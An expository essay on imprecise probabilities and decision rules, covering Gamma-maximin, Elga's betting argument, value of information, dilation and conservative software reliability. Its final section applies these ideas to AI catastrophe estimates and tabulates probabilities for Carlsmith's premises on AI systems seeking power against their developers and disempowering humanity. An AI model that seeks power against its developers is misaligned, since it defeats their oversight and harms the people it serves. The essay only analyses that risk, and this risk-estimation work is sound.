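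E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is the best at some probability in the range. Option 2 is best below 40%, option 3 from 40% to 67%, and option 1 above that. Option 5 is never best, so this rule rejects it. Maximality keeps option 5 because no single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. Option 2 beats it only below 41%, and option 3 only above 35%.

Gamma-maximin chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value. Here that is option 5, the one that E-admissibility rejects.

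| Rule | Heads 45 to 60% | Heads 28 to 70% | Heads 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | All six |
| Maximality | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | All six |
| E-admissibility | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Gamma-maximin | 3 | 5 | 5 |

All the rules give the same answer when the bound settles the choice. As the bound widens, three of them return more options, while Gamma-maximin still returns one, even if the person knows nothing about the coin. Troffaes finds Gamma-maximin appropriate for someone who cares only about the most pessimistic case and thinks interval dominance arguably keeps too many options, but he doesn't choose a best rule.

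Option 5 has a further weakness if the person can randomise. Choosing option 2 with a probability of 20% and option 3 otherwise has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats 2.35. But many real decisions don't allow this. For example, an official would have trouble justifying the use of a random number to decide whether to reinforce a dam.

For the dam, with bounds of 1% and 30% and a break-even probability of 5%, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all keep both options. Gamma-maximin selects reinforcing, which costs 50 million, because not reinforcing has an expected cost of 300 million at the upper bound. In a simple protection decision like this one, gamma-maximin amounts to treating the upper bound as the probability.

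### Two bets that win together

Critics say rules that leave several options open let people give up money needlessly. Elga (2010) makes the strongest case in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, using two bets. Suppose someone puts the probability of rain tomorrow between 10% and 80%. They know they will be offered both bets in quick succession and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Bet A loses 10 if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

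| Bets taken | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | +15 |
| B only | +15 | −10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of rain is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and B if p is above 40%, so anyone with an exact probability takes at least one of them. A range from 10% to 80% doesn't determine whether to take either bet. If a rule lets people refuse any unsettled bet, they can refuse A and then B, and end up with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed them 5.

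Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person who knew all this in advance would refuse both bets. He admits that he has no further argument for it. He then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both but still allows some freedom to a person who has a range of probabilities, and argues that none works.

One candidate rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. Someone who follows it takes both bets, but must also value at exactly 45 a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. Elga asks how evidence too thin to support a probability of exactly 45% could support a price of exactly 45.

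Another possibility is that choosing changes the range. Someone who refuses bet A could narrow their range to between 60% and 80%, which would make bet B attractive. Elga objects that a choice is not evidence about the weather. Under this rule, people would have to become more confident of rain if they put on a rain poncho and less confident if they put on a suede jacket.

A person could also refuse bet A while planning to take bet B. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She has refused A and now faces B. On another day she might be offered only B, with the same beliefs about rain and the same money at stake. The planning rule lets her refuse B on that day but not now, although nothing she cares about differs. If Sally loses nothing by breaking a plan, Elga sees no reason for her to stick to it. He makes the same objection to a rule that permits refusing either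 bet but forbids refusing both in sequence.

### Choosing a plan instead of a bet

Elga later conceded that his argument fails against one rule, Gamma-maximin. Sahlin and Weirich defended this rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and their defence depends on looking ahead. Suppose Sally follows the rule and has a range of 10% to 80%. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse B too, because B's worst case is an average loss of 7.5. If she takes A, she will also take B, because A alone could lose 5 on average, while the pair wins 5 for certain. She can foresee that refusing A will leave her with nothing and taking it will lead to a certain gain of 5, so she takes A.

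In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepted this reasoning but pointed out another awkward consequence of Gamma-maximin, which is that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Other defenders reject Elga's premise. Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability in both choices, and accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with probability ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions without meeting those assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument would prove too much, because it would also show that any two goods can be compared, since incomparable goods cause similar trouble in a sequence of choices.

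A simpler reply can be drawn from the table of payoffs. Taking both bets beats taking neither in either kind of weather, so someone who chooses among the four plans at the outset can reject "neither" without using any probability. The difficulty arises only later, if Sally has refused A and must decide whether to keep to her plan. That is a problem for someone like Sally, but less of one for a public agency, which can sign contracts and usually faces penalties for breaking them.

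An agency could make the mistake that Elga's bets illustrate. A flood wall is worth its cost in a wet decade and a pipeline in a dry one. An agency with a wide range for rainfall that considers each proposal separately might reject both, even if building the two together would be worthwhile whatever the weather. It should compare combinations of projects where it can.

A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares the title *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* with Elga's paper, cites his argument as a reason not to worry about the claim that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action over another. That claim relies on imprecise probabilities. But Elga concludes only that a perfectly rational person has some exact probability. He says that two people with the same evidence might be entitled to different ones, so his argument doesn't determine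 which probability an altruist should use.

### Which input to study

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that representing such incomparability is part of what imprecise probabilities are for. This answer is more persuasive if people can also use the indecision to work out what to do next, for example by identifying the missing information that matters most.

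Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, propose a method for this that they call pinching. The analyst pretends to know one input, replaces its bounds with a single value or a precise distribution, and repeats the calculation. The percentage by which the output narrows is

100 × (1 − width after pinching / width before).

Analysts usually measure the width of an output p-box as the area between its two curves. They can rank which inputs to study by making each one more precise in turn and measuring how much that area shrinks.

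Their main example is a sea dike with a facing of heavy blocks. An engineering formula gives its safety margin as

Z = ΔD − H tan α / (M cos α √s),

where Δ is the relative density of the blocks, D their thickness, H the height of the waves, α the slope of the facing and s the steepness of the waves. The analysts added the factor M to represent their doubts about the formula itself. If Z is negative, the dike isn't strong enough. Four of the inputs have only intervals. Wave height and steepness have distributions of known shape with uncertain parameters.

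| Calculation | Chance that the dike is too weak |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo with a precise distribution for each input | 0.0000141 |
| Monte Carlo that separates variation from ignorance, 10,000 runs | 0.00015 on average, 0.008 at most |
| Bounds, inputs independent | 0 to 0.044 |
| Bounds, dependence unknown | 0 to about 0.24 |

Ferson and Tucker's upper bound is thousands of times larger than the risk first calculated, but their lower bound is 0. Their conclusion that the risk itself is thousands of times larger therefore overstates their result. The risk reaches the upper bound only if eight uncertain quantities all lie at the unfavourable ends of their ranges. Ferson and Tucker consider this entirely plausible, whereas the Monte Carlo simulations assign it a very low probability.

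How much the disagreement matters depends on the price of strengthening the dike. If the break-even probability is 0.05, strengthening is not worthwhile under any of the first three calculations, and only the one with unknown dependence leaves the choice undecided. If it is 0.001, strengthening is not worthwhile based on either simulation's average, but neither pair of bounds is enough to decide.

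Pinching each input to its central estimate, with the inputs assumed independent, gave the following results. The last column shows how much the answer depends on which value or distribution the analyst assumes for the pinched input.

| Input | Reduction in width | Range over all possible pinchings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the formula (M) | 53% | 41 to 60% |
| Wave height | 23% | 15 to 30% |
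| Block thickness | 10% | 9.2 to 11% |
| Slope | 6.5% | 3.8 to 9.1% |
| Block density | 5.5% | 4.7 to 5.7% |
| Wave steepness | 3.6% | 2.0 to 5.2% |

The top three inputs keep their order however the analyst does the pinching. This ranking is useful because it shows that the engineers should improve their model before they measure more waves, which isn't obvious. It differs from a ranking of which inputs to change, since a small change in wave steepness has the largest effect on the safety margin, but studying steepness would barely narrow the result. The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because width, unlike variance, doesn't generally divide into a share for each input.

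Some rankings are less stable. In one of their smaller examples, where the dependence between two quantities is unknown, pinching one of them narrows the bounds on the sum by 0 to 66%, depending on the distribution the analyst picks.

A more basic limitation is that pinching measures the width of the output, not whether the decision is settled. Suppose the break-even probability for strengthening the dike is 0.001 and the engineers learn M. If M is 4.1, the middle of its range, the upper bound on the chance of failure falls from 0.044 to less than 0.0001, and they can leave the dike alone. If M is 3.0, the upper bound stays at about 0.044 and the choice remains open. Learning an input could also narrow the output very little and still settle a choice, if the bound only just crosses the break-even probability.

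### What information is worth

Value-of-information analysis addresses this by estimating how much a better decision would be worth. In its simplest form, it compares choosing now with choosing after learning the truth. Someone who knew the dam's fate would spend 50 million on reinforcing it only if it was going to fail. If the probability of failure is 10%, they would spend 5 million on average, compared with 50 million for reinforcing without knowing, so perfect information is worth 45 million.

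An analyst with bounds of 1% and 30% can repeat this calculation for each probability between them. Perfect information is worth 9.5 million at 1%, 47.5 million at 5% and 35 million at 30%. It is worth most at 5%, the break-even probability, because the official is least sure what to do there. An analyst who checked only the two bounds would miss this highest value.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) distinguishes this range from the value of information to someone who follows a particular rule. A person who uses Gamma-maximin compares options by the average outcome each one guarantees. Without information, the best guarantee for the dam is a cost of 50 million. With perfect information, the worst average cost is 15 million, at a failure probability of 30%, so the information is worth 35 million to this person.

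Here that figure falls inside the range from 9.5 to 47.5 million, but in other problems it can fall outside. Iskandar constructs a choice in which perfect information is worth at most 1 under any single probability and 2 under Gamma-maximin. This happens because the worst-case probability under Gamma-maximin can be different before and after the information arrives. The gap disappears if the person can randomise between the options.

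Iskandar's main example compares standard care with a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy, so that fewer patients need hospital care. He values a year of life in full health at £20,000 and subtracts the costs. The evidence allows three estimates of how well the drug works, two of the risk of needing hospital care without it, and two of the risk of dying in hospital. Together these give 12 precise distributions. His credal set contains all 12 and every weighted mixture of them.

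The reference distribution favours the drug by about £150 per patient and makes perfect information worth £329. Over the whole credal set, perfect information is worth from £84 to £514, and under Gamma-maximin it is worth about £189. The best treatment also depends on the distribution, since those that rely on the trial alone favour the drug and those with a conservative estimate of its effect favour standard care.

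| Minimum value needed to justify research, per patient | Reference distribution only | Whole credal set |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| £250 | Worthwhile | Depends on the distribution |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

A wide bound can therefore be enough to decide whether to do research even when it is too wide to decide which treatment to give. At £50 and at £800, the sixfold range does not change the decision about research. At £250, an analyst who used only the reference distribution would have recommended research without noticing that other defensible distributions lead to the opposite recommendation.

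The upper end of the range deserves some suspicion. Perfect information is worth at most £349 under each of the 12 distributions. The £514 comes from a mixture of two of them, weighted so that the treatments are equally good. Iskandar discloses this and reports both numbers. But nobody has defended that mixture as a description of the evidence, and including it would change the conclusion for a funder whose minimum was £400.

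Also, no study can provide perfect information. Under the reference distribution, Iskandar estimates that a trial with 20 patients in each group would be worth £97 per patient, one with 150 £243, and one with 2,000 £320. These values are before subtracting the cost of the trial.

Information can even have a negative value. Suppose a bet wins 1 if two fair coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the coins are rigged either to match always or to differ always. Nobody knows which, and seeing one coin doesn't reveal it. Someone who had to base the decision to bet on that coin, say by betting only on heads, would lose half a unit on average if the coins always differed. Refusing the bet guarantees 0. The harm in this example, adapted from one of Iskandar's, comes from having to act on the information. He proves that under Gamma-maximin, information can't have a negative value for people who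 can commit in advance to ignoring it, and argues that those who set research priorities can normally make that commitment.

Someone who will reconsider after seeing the evidence doesn't have this protection. They may foresee that the evidence will lead them to a choice they now think is bad, so Gamma-maximin can lead them to pay to stay ignorant, as Elga complained. Iskandar notes that E-admissibility and maximality fit better with the idea that free evidence never hurts. But those rules can return several options, so they don't give information a single value unless the analyst adds a way to choose among them.

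### A hidden rule in place of a hidden distribution

A Bayesian can accept all of this and still say that someone has to act. Waiting for a study is an action too, and the dam may fail before the results arrive. If the bound doesn't settle the choice, the official must choose by some rule, and the Bayesian will ask what justifies it. The evidence doesn't determine whether to prepare for the worst case, use the midpoint, or pick any option that E-admissibility allows. Defenders of bounds complain that people who use a precise distribution hide a judgment, but an official who uses a bound without stating the decision rule also hides one.

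In the dam example, an official using gamma-maximin makes the same choice as a Bayesian who thinks the probability of failure is 30%, and one using the midpoint rule makes the same choice as a Bayesian who thinks it is 15.5%. Elga's objection to exact prices applies here, because it is odd that evidence too weak to support either number as a probability should be strong enough to determine what the official does.

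The defender's best answer is that the rule can be stated openly and isn't a claim about the dam. Engineers can report 1% to 30%, and the official can say that public safety calls for preparing for the worst case. A critic can then dispute the official's caution without disputing the engineers' evidence. If the engineers had reported 30% as their probability, nobody could have told how much of that figure reflected caution. Using a rule also isn't always equivalent to assuming a single distribution. In the coin example, Gamma-maximin chooses option 5, which isn't the best choice at any probability of heads. The Bayesian will count that against the rule, but it shows that the two methods are different.

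Gamma-maximin also gives great weight to the endpoints, which are often the least reliable numbers in the analysis. Greenland's question about why a bound was 0.70 and not 0.67 matters much more when the bound determines the decision. The official can check how much the dam decision depends on the upper bound by varying it. Gamma-maximin recommends reinforcement whether the bound is 30%, 20% or 10%, and the recommendation changes only if the engineers can justify an upper bound below 5%.

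## Whether evidence can narrow a wide bound

Engineers usually try to justify lowering an upper bound by testing. Critics of imprecise probability object that testing can't help someone who starts from complete ignorance, because a range that excludes nothing before the tests will still exclude nothing after them. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem at least to Isaac Levi in 1980.

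Suppose a safety valve has to open on demand, and nobody knows how often it fails. An analyst could describe the unknown failure rate with a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act like failures and successes that the analyst has already seen. Its mean is a/(a + b). After k failures in n trials, the mean becomes

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The valve then opens 1,000 times without failing.

| a | b | Mean failure rate before the test | Mean after the test |
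|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

An analyst who has not ruled out any beta distribution has to keep them all, and their means after the test still fill the interval from 0 to 1. A million trials wouldn't narrow it, because some of the distributions have a parameter of a trillion or more, and that many trials would barely move their means.

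Every estimate in the table fell, so the test changes the estimate from each prior even though it does not narrow the range as a whole. The same thing happens with two rival hypotheses. *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology* (Elkin, 2017) discusses a calculation by Susanna Rinard in which the evidence is certain under one hypothesis and has a 1 in 10 chance under the other. Someone who gave the first hypothesis a probability of 1% moves to 9%, someone at 50% moves to 91%, and someone at 99% moves to 99.9%. If the analyst allows every starting probability from 0 to 1, the final probabilities still cover that whole range.

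Removing people who are already certain does not solve the problem, since none of the beta distributions expresses certainty. Yann Benétreau-Dupin would therefore also exclude distributions so sharp that they would need an unreasonable amount of evidence to change. Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Walley called vacuous models "rather trivial" and didn't expect them to be useful in practice, but he thought priors close to vacuous could lead to reasonable conclusions.

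Another possibility is to change the updating rule so that the analyst discards any prior that made the evidence too improbable. The last prior in the table, for example, gave 1,000 successes in a row a probability below 1 in 10^3,400. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this idea but says it needs more work. If the analyst discards priors that gave the test result less than a 1% chance, the highest remaining estimate of the failure rate is 0.0046. With a cutoff of 0.1%, it is 0.0069. The range shrinks, but its size depends on the cutoff.

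Elkin would let people start with complete ignorance and replace their whole set of probabilities when evidence arrives. In his example, someone who knows nothing about a coin learns that it is fair and adopts a probability of 1/2, but that evidence gives the probability directly. For harder cases, such as the valve, he concedes that he has no precise rule for choosing the new set.

### Limiting the strength of the priors

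Walley's own solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, allows every prior mean but fixes the total a + b at a number s. Since a can then lie anywhere between 0 and s, the estimate after k failures in n trials lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

Before any trials, this range is vacuous. After 1,000 trials without a failure, with s = 2, it runs from 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.002. These are the failure rates the analyst would get if there had been two more trials, counted first as both successes and then as both failures.

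Walley used the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, for problems in which the analyst can't list the possible outcomes, such as predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag of unknown contents. Suppose the first six marbles are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next marble a 25% chance of being red if the categories are "red" and "other", 22% if they are the three colours seen so far, and 8% if there are 20 colours on the list. Walley's bounds with s = 2 are 12.5% and 37.5% however the analyst lists the colours.

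The choice of s matters a great deal. The table below shows the upper bounds after 1,000 trials without a failure. The lower bounds are all 0.

| s | Estimated failure rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) describes the problems with extreme values of s. If s is close to 0, the analyst learns too quickly, and a single success makes them almost certain that the valve never fails. If s has no limit, the analyst never learns anything.

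He recommends setting s to 1 or 2, mainly so that the bounds include the answers from standard methods. For example, suppose eight of ten trials succeed and a researcher wants to know whether the true success rate exceeds one half. A significance test measures how surprising that result would be if the rate were exactly one half. The test gives a value from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on the researcher's rule for when to stop and whether the observed result itself counts as extreme. With s = 1, Walley's model gives exactly these two numbers as bounds on the probability that the rate is one half or less. Some arguments based on problems with many categories favor s = 2, but Bernard considered the choice unsettled.

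Agreement with other methods is a reasonable standard, but it isn't evidence about valves. An engineer with long experience of similar valves might start with a = 10 and b = 990, a failure rate of 1%. After the test, this engineer's estimate would be 0.5%, well above the upper bound of 0.2%. The interval [0, 0.002] therefore leaves out some reasonable opinions, because it covers only those of people whose initial opinions were weak enough for a few trials to change.

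So s is the kind of assumption that advocates of bounds set out to avoid, and Greenland could ask why it is 2 and not 3. But it is milder than assuming a uniform distribution, because it leaves the initial range vacuous, anyone can repeat the calculation with another value, and its effect on the estimated failure rate shrinks as trials accumulate. Its effect on other questions can last longer. In one of Bernard's examples, 100 trials produce no events, and with s = 1 the probability that the true rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 could be anything from 0 to 90%. The model also needs repeated trials with a constant chance of failure, and nobody has such a record for an AI catastrophe.

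### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also turn an exact probability into a vacuous range. In an example from Applied Biomathematics, a trickster tosses a fair coin and then makes a second "toss" by either leaving the coin as it is or turning it over. Let q be the unknown probability that he leaves it. Before the first toss, the chance that the second shows heads is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

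whatever q is. If the first toss shows heads, the chance of heads on the second is q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it shows tails, the chance is 1 − q, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. An observer therefore knows in advance that seeing the first toss will replace a probability of exactly ½ with [0, 1].

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. It occurs when new evidence moves Bayesians with different priors further apart. If one observer thinks q is 0.9 and another thinks it is 0.1, they agree on 50% at the start. After seeing heads, one says 90% and the other 10%, though neither has reasoned badly.

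The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation counts against imprecise probabilities. He imagined a fair coin and a claim about which someone knows nothing. A friend writes the claim on one side of the coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the coin's markings and tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up. The coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads goes from ½ to [0, 1]. White found it absurd that such apparently irrelevant evidence should change the probability. He also appealed to the principle that people should already hold any opinion they know they will come to hold. The person knows that the range will be [0, 1] whichever side lands up, so by this principle it should have been [0, 1] before the toss, even though the coin is fair.

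James Joyce and others reply that a range is only a summary of a credal set. In the trickster example, the member of the set with q = 0.9 moves to 90% after heads and to 10% after tails, which average to the original ½. Every other member satisfies White's principle in the same way. The two observations lead to different credal sets with the same range, and the evidence is irrelevant only for the member that makes leaving and turning the coin equally likely. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but someone who has to bet on the second toss still has less guidance after seeing the first.

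The patient whose test result went missing is a more practical case. Suppose one person in 100 has the disease and the test is always right. The result may be missing because it was positive or because it was negative, so the 1% chance dilates to a vacuous range of 0% to 100%. If the analyst can say that neither result is more than ten times as likely to go missing as the other, the range is only 0.1% to 9%. A rough judgment about how the evidence reached the analyst can therefore prevent most of the dilation.

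### Whether to refuse free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a choice worse on average for someone with exact probabilities. With imprecise probabilities, dilation can make this result fail. Suppose a ticket wins 11 if the trickster's second toss is heads and loses 9 otherwise. It is worth 1 on average to someone who hasn't seen the first toss. After seeing it, the worst case is a certain loss of 9, so a person who follows Gamma-maximin refuses the ticket and gets nothing. If they foresee this, they should be willing to pay almost 1 to avoid looking, which is the consequence Elga complained about.

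Applied Biomathematics denies that people would pay to avoid such evidence, arguing that imprecision is not the same as probability. But the willingness to pay in the example follows from the decision rule, not from confusing the two. Committing in advance to buy the ticket would again avoid the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele argued in 2016 that part of Good's result still holds for people with imprecise probabilities.

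A wider range doesn't always make a decision harder. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant a switch. At first, each door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. After the host opens a door, the chance is between 0 and 1/2 for the contestant's door and between 1/2 and 1 for the other closed door, because nobody knows which door the host would open if both of the other doors hid goats. The evidence has replaced exact probabilities with wide ranges, but switching is at least as good as staying throughout those ranges.

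A wide range also doesn't necessarily mean that evidence is scarce, since the range for the second toss was narrowest before the observer had seen anything. Some researchers would prevent dilation by changing the updating rule. In interval analysis, for example, new information can only remove possible values, so dilation doesn't occur.

### Finding the worst case from a few beliefs

Software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference as a compromise. The assessor states only a few prior beliefs that they can defend, then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

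The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s shows why Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The designers required the software in the reactor's main protection system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system. Bishop and colleagues recall that some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain.

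To test this reasoning, suppose an expert says only that they are 99% confident that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, it fails exactly that often if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

which is ten times too high to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. However strict the first figure is, the expert would need more than 99.9% confidence in it. Bishop and colleagues call this approach "very unforgiving" until the assessor adds extensive evidence of operation without failures.

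Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how much such evidence can help. Their assessor states one belief, the probability P that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose it has handled n demands without failing, and the assessor wants the chance that it will handle n more. If it does have faults, let z be its chance of surviving n demands. Bayes's rule gives

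R = (P + (1 − P)z²) / (P + (1 − P)z),

where R is the chance of surviving the next n. The assessor has said nothing about z, so the method looks for the value that makes R lowest. If z is 0, faulty software would already have failed, so R is 1. If z is 1, even faulty software never fails in practice, and R is again 1. The worst case is in between. (Spreading the doubt over several values of z can't make it worse, because for a given average of z, the average of z² is lowest when z has only one value.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

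lowest R = 2√P/(1 + √P).

| Prior probability of no faults | Worst-case chance of n successes, before testing | Worst-case chance of n more, after n successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

An assessor who refuses to state any belief is in the first row and learns nothing from the test. With P = 50%, a successful test raises the guaranteed minimum from 50% to 83%. If the test had 1,000 demands, the worst case is software that fails about once in 1,100 demands. Such software had a 41% chance of passing the test but will probably fail during the next 1,000 demands.

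A prior that looks pessimistic may not be the worst one. If the assessor assumed that faulty software fails every time, a single success would prove that the software had no faults. The worst prior depends on the observations and the question, so Strigini and Povyakalo warn against reusing it for another question.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) generalises the method to any number of stated beliefs. As the assessor describes a prior in more detail, the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. The paper also shows that an assessor who states only part of a prior may need far more tests. To claim a 99% chance that the software will handle 46 future demands, a Bayesian with a uniform prior needs 4,602 tests without a failure. An assessor who states only three probabilities from that same prior,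 for failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, needs 46,861.

A failure during testing can bring inertia back. If the boundary between the upper two ranges is raised from 1 in 10,000 to above about 1 in 4,600, then after a single failure, no number of later successes can justify the claim. In the worst case, all the probability in the lowest range is on perfect software, which the failure has ruled out. The probability in the middle range is then all at the upper end of that range, and no run of successes can bring the estimate below that point.

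The result also depends on assuming that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to avoid this assumption, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to autonomous vehicles because proving very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. Beliefs formed before the testing must therefore supplement the results, so the conclusion depends on whether those beliefs are justified. For software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing such beliefs on formal proofs or on the developer's record with similar products, but they admit that nobody can be sure those earlier products had no faults.

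But the assessor doesn't need an exact value for P. A claim that software has at least a 95% chance of surviving as many demands as it has already handled requires P to be at least 82%. A regulator who doubts the assessor's figure of 90% therefore only has to decide whether the evidence supports 82%.

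## AI catastrophe estimates whose inputs span orders of magnitude

Analysts can't run repeated trials to measure how often an AI catastrophe happens, so they describe a chain of events that would lead to one, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier steps, and multiply these probabilities. Informed people can disagree about a single step by a factor of a hundred or more, so the product can vary enormously.

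Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. The analyst knows only that the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, lies between 0.01 and 1.

### Multiplying six poorly known probabilities

An analyst who uses only the limits multiplies the six lower ones and then the six upper ones:

0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹² and 1⁶ = 1.

The probability of catastrophe is therefore somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty.

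Another analyst treats each of the six numbers as uniformly distributed between 0.01 and 1, with a mean of 0.505. Since the catastrophe can happen only once, its probability is the mean of the product, as with the dam. If the six numbers are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

0.505⁶ ≈ 0.017.

A third analyst uses a log-uniform distribution, which makes all orders of magnitude equally likely. Its mean is (1 − 0.01)/ln 100, or about 0.215. With independence, the probability of catastrophe is

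0.215⁶ ≈ 0.0001.

The median of this product is 10⁻⁶. The mean is a hundred times higher because a few combinations of high values pull it up. The product exceeds 1% in one case in 720, but those cases account for a third of the mean. An analyst who reported the median as the probability of catastrophe would understate that probability by a factor of 100.

Now suppose the six numbers are log-uniform but fully dependent, so that all six equal the same unknown number p. The probability of catastrophe is the mean of p⁶:

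(1 − 0.01⁶)/(6 × ln 100) ≈ 0.036.

An analyst can also accept the log-uniform distributions and leave their dependence unknown. The product's mean is highest under full dependence, because the high values of the six numbers then coincide. Its minimum follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the mean of a positive quantity is at least 10 raised to the mean of its base-10 logarithm. Each of the six numbers has a mean logarithm of −1, so the logarithm of their product has a mean of −6 under any dependence, and the product has a mean of at least 10⁻⁶. The mean equals 10⁻⁶ if the product never varies, which happens, for example, when the numbers form three pairs and each pair always multiplies to 0.01.

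| What the analyst assumes about the six numbers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Only the limits | 10⁻¹² to 1 |
| Uniform, independent | 0.017 |
| Uniform, dependence unknown | 0.003 to 0.14 |
| Log-uniform, independent | 0.0001 |
| Log-uniform, fully dependent | 0.036 |
| Log-uniform, dependence unknown | 10⁻⁶ to 0.036 |

This table gives each camp an argument against the other. The precise answers differ by a factor of more than 300, and the limits give no reason to prefer any of them. But the interval in the first row excludes almost nothing, so it would settle almost no decisions. The last row is a compromise between the two. It keeps the probability below 4% without any assumption about dependence, but that ceiling depends on the log-uniform shape and rises to 14% with the uniform shape.

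### Why conditional probabilities don't remove the problem

The dependence in the table is between the analyst's uncertainties about the six numbers. It matters even though each step's probability takes the earlier steps as given, because that conditioning handles only dependence between the events.

Suppose an estimate has two steps, whose conditional probabilities are either both 0.9 or both 0.1, with even odds. The chance that both steps happen is then either 0.81 or 0.01, which averages 0.41. Multiplying the average for each step gives only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For AI, one hidden fact could affect several steps in this way. If AI systems are harder to control than the analyst thinks, developers are more likely to release dangerous ones, and people are more likely to fail to stop them afterwards.

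A Bayesian can get the right answer with a single number per step, but only by updating on each step before estimating the next. In the two-step case, the first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, that is evidence that both numbers are 0.9, which raises the probability of the second step to 0.82. With six fully dependent log-uniform numbers, the correct probabilities are about 21%, 50%, 67%, 75%, 80% and 83%, and their product is 0.036. An analyst who forgets to update gives 21% six times, which would look reasonable at each step but produces a final estimate near 0.0001.

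### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind also has six steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered whether AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

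Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and twelve reviews with probabilities became public between 2021 and 2023. Nine of the reviewers gave an exact number for every premise. Each premise after the first assumes the earlier ones are true. Open Philanthropy also paid the company Good Judgment for forecasts by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

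| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 25 to 90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20 to 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1 to 80% | 58% |
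| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 10 to 90% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5 to 95% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50 to 98% | 40% |

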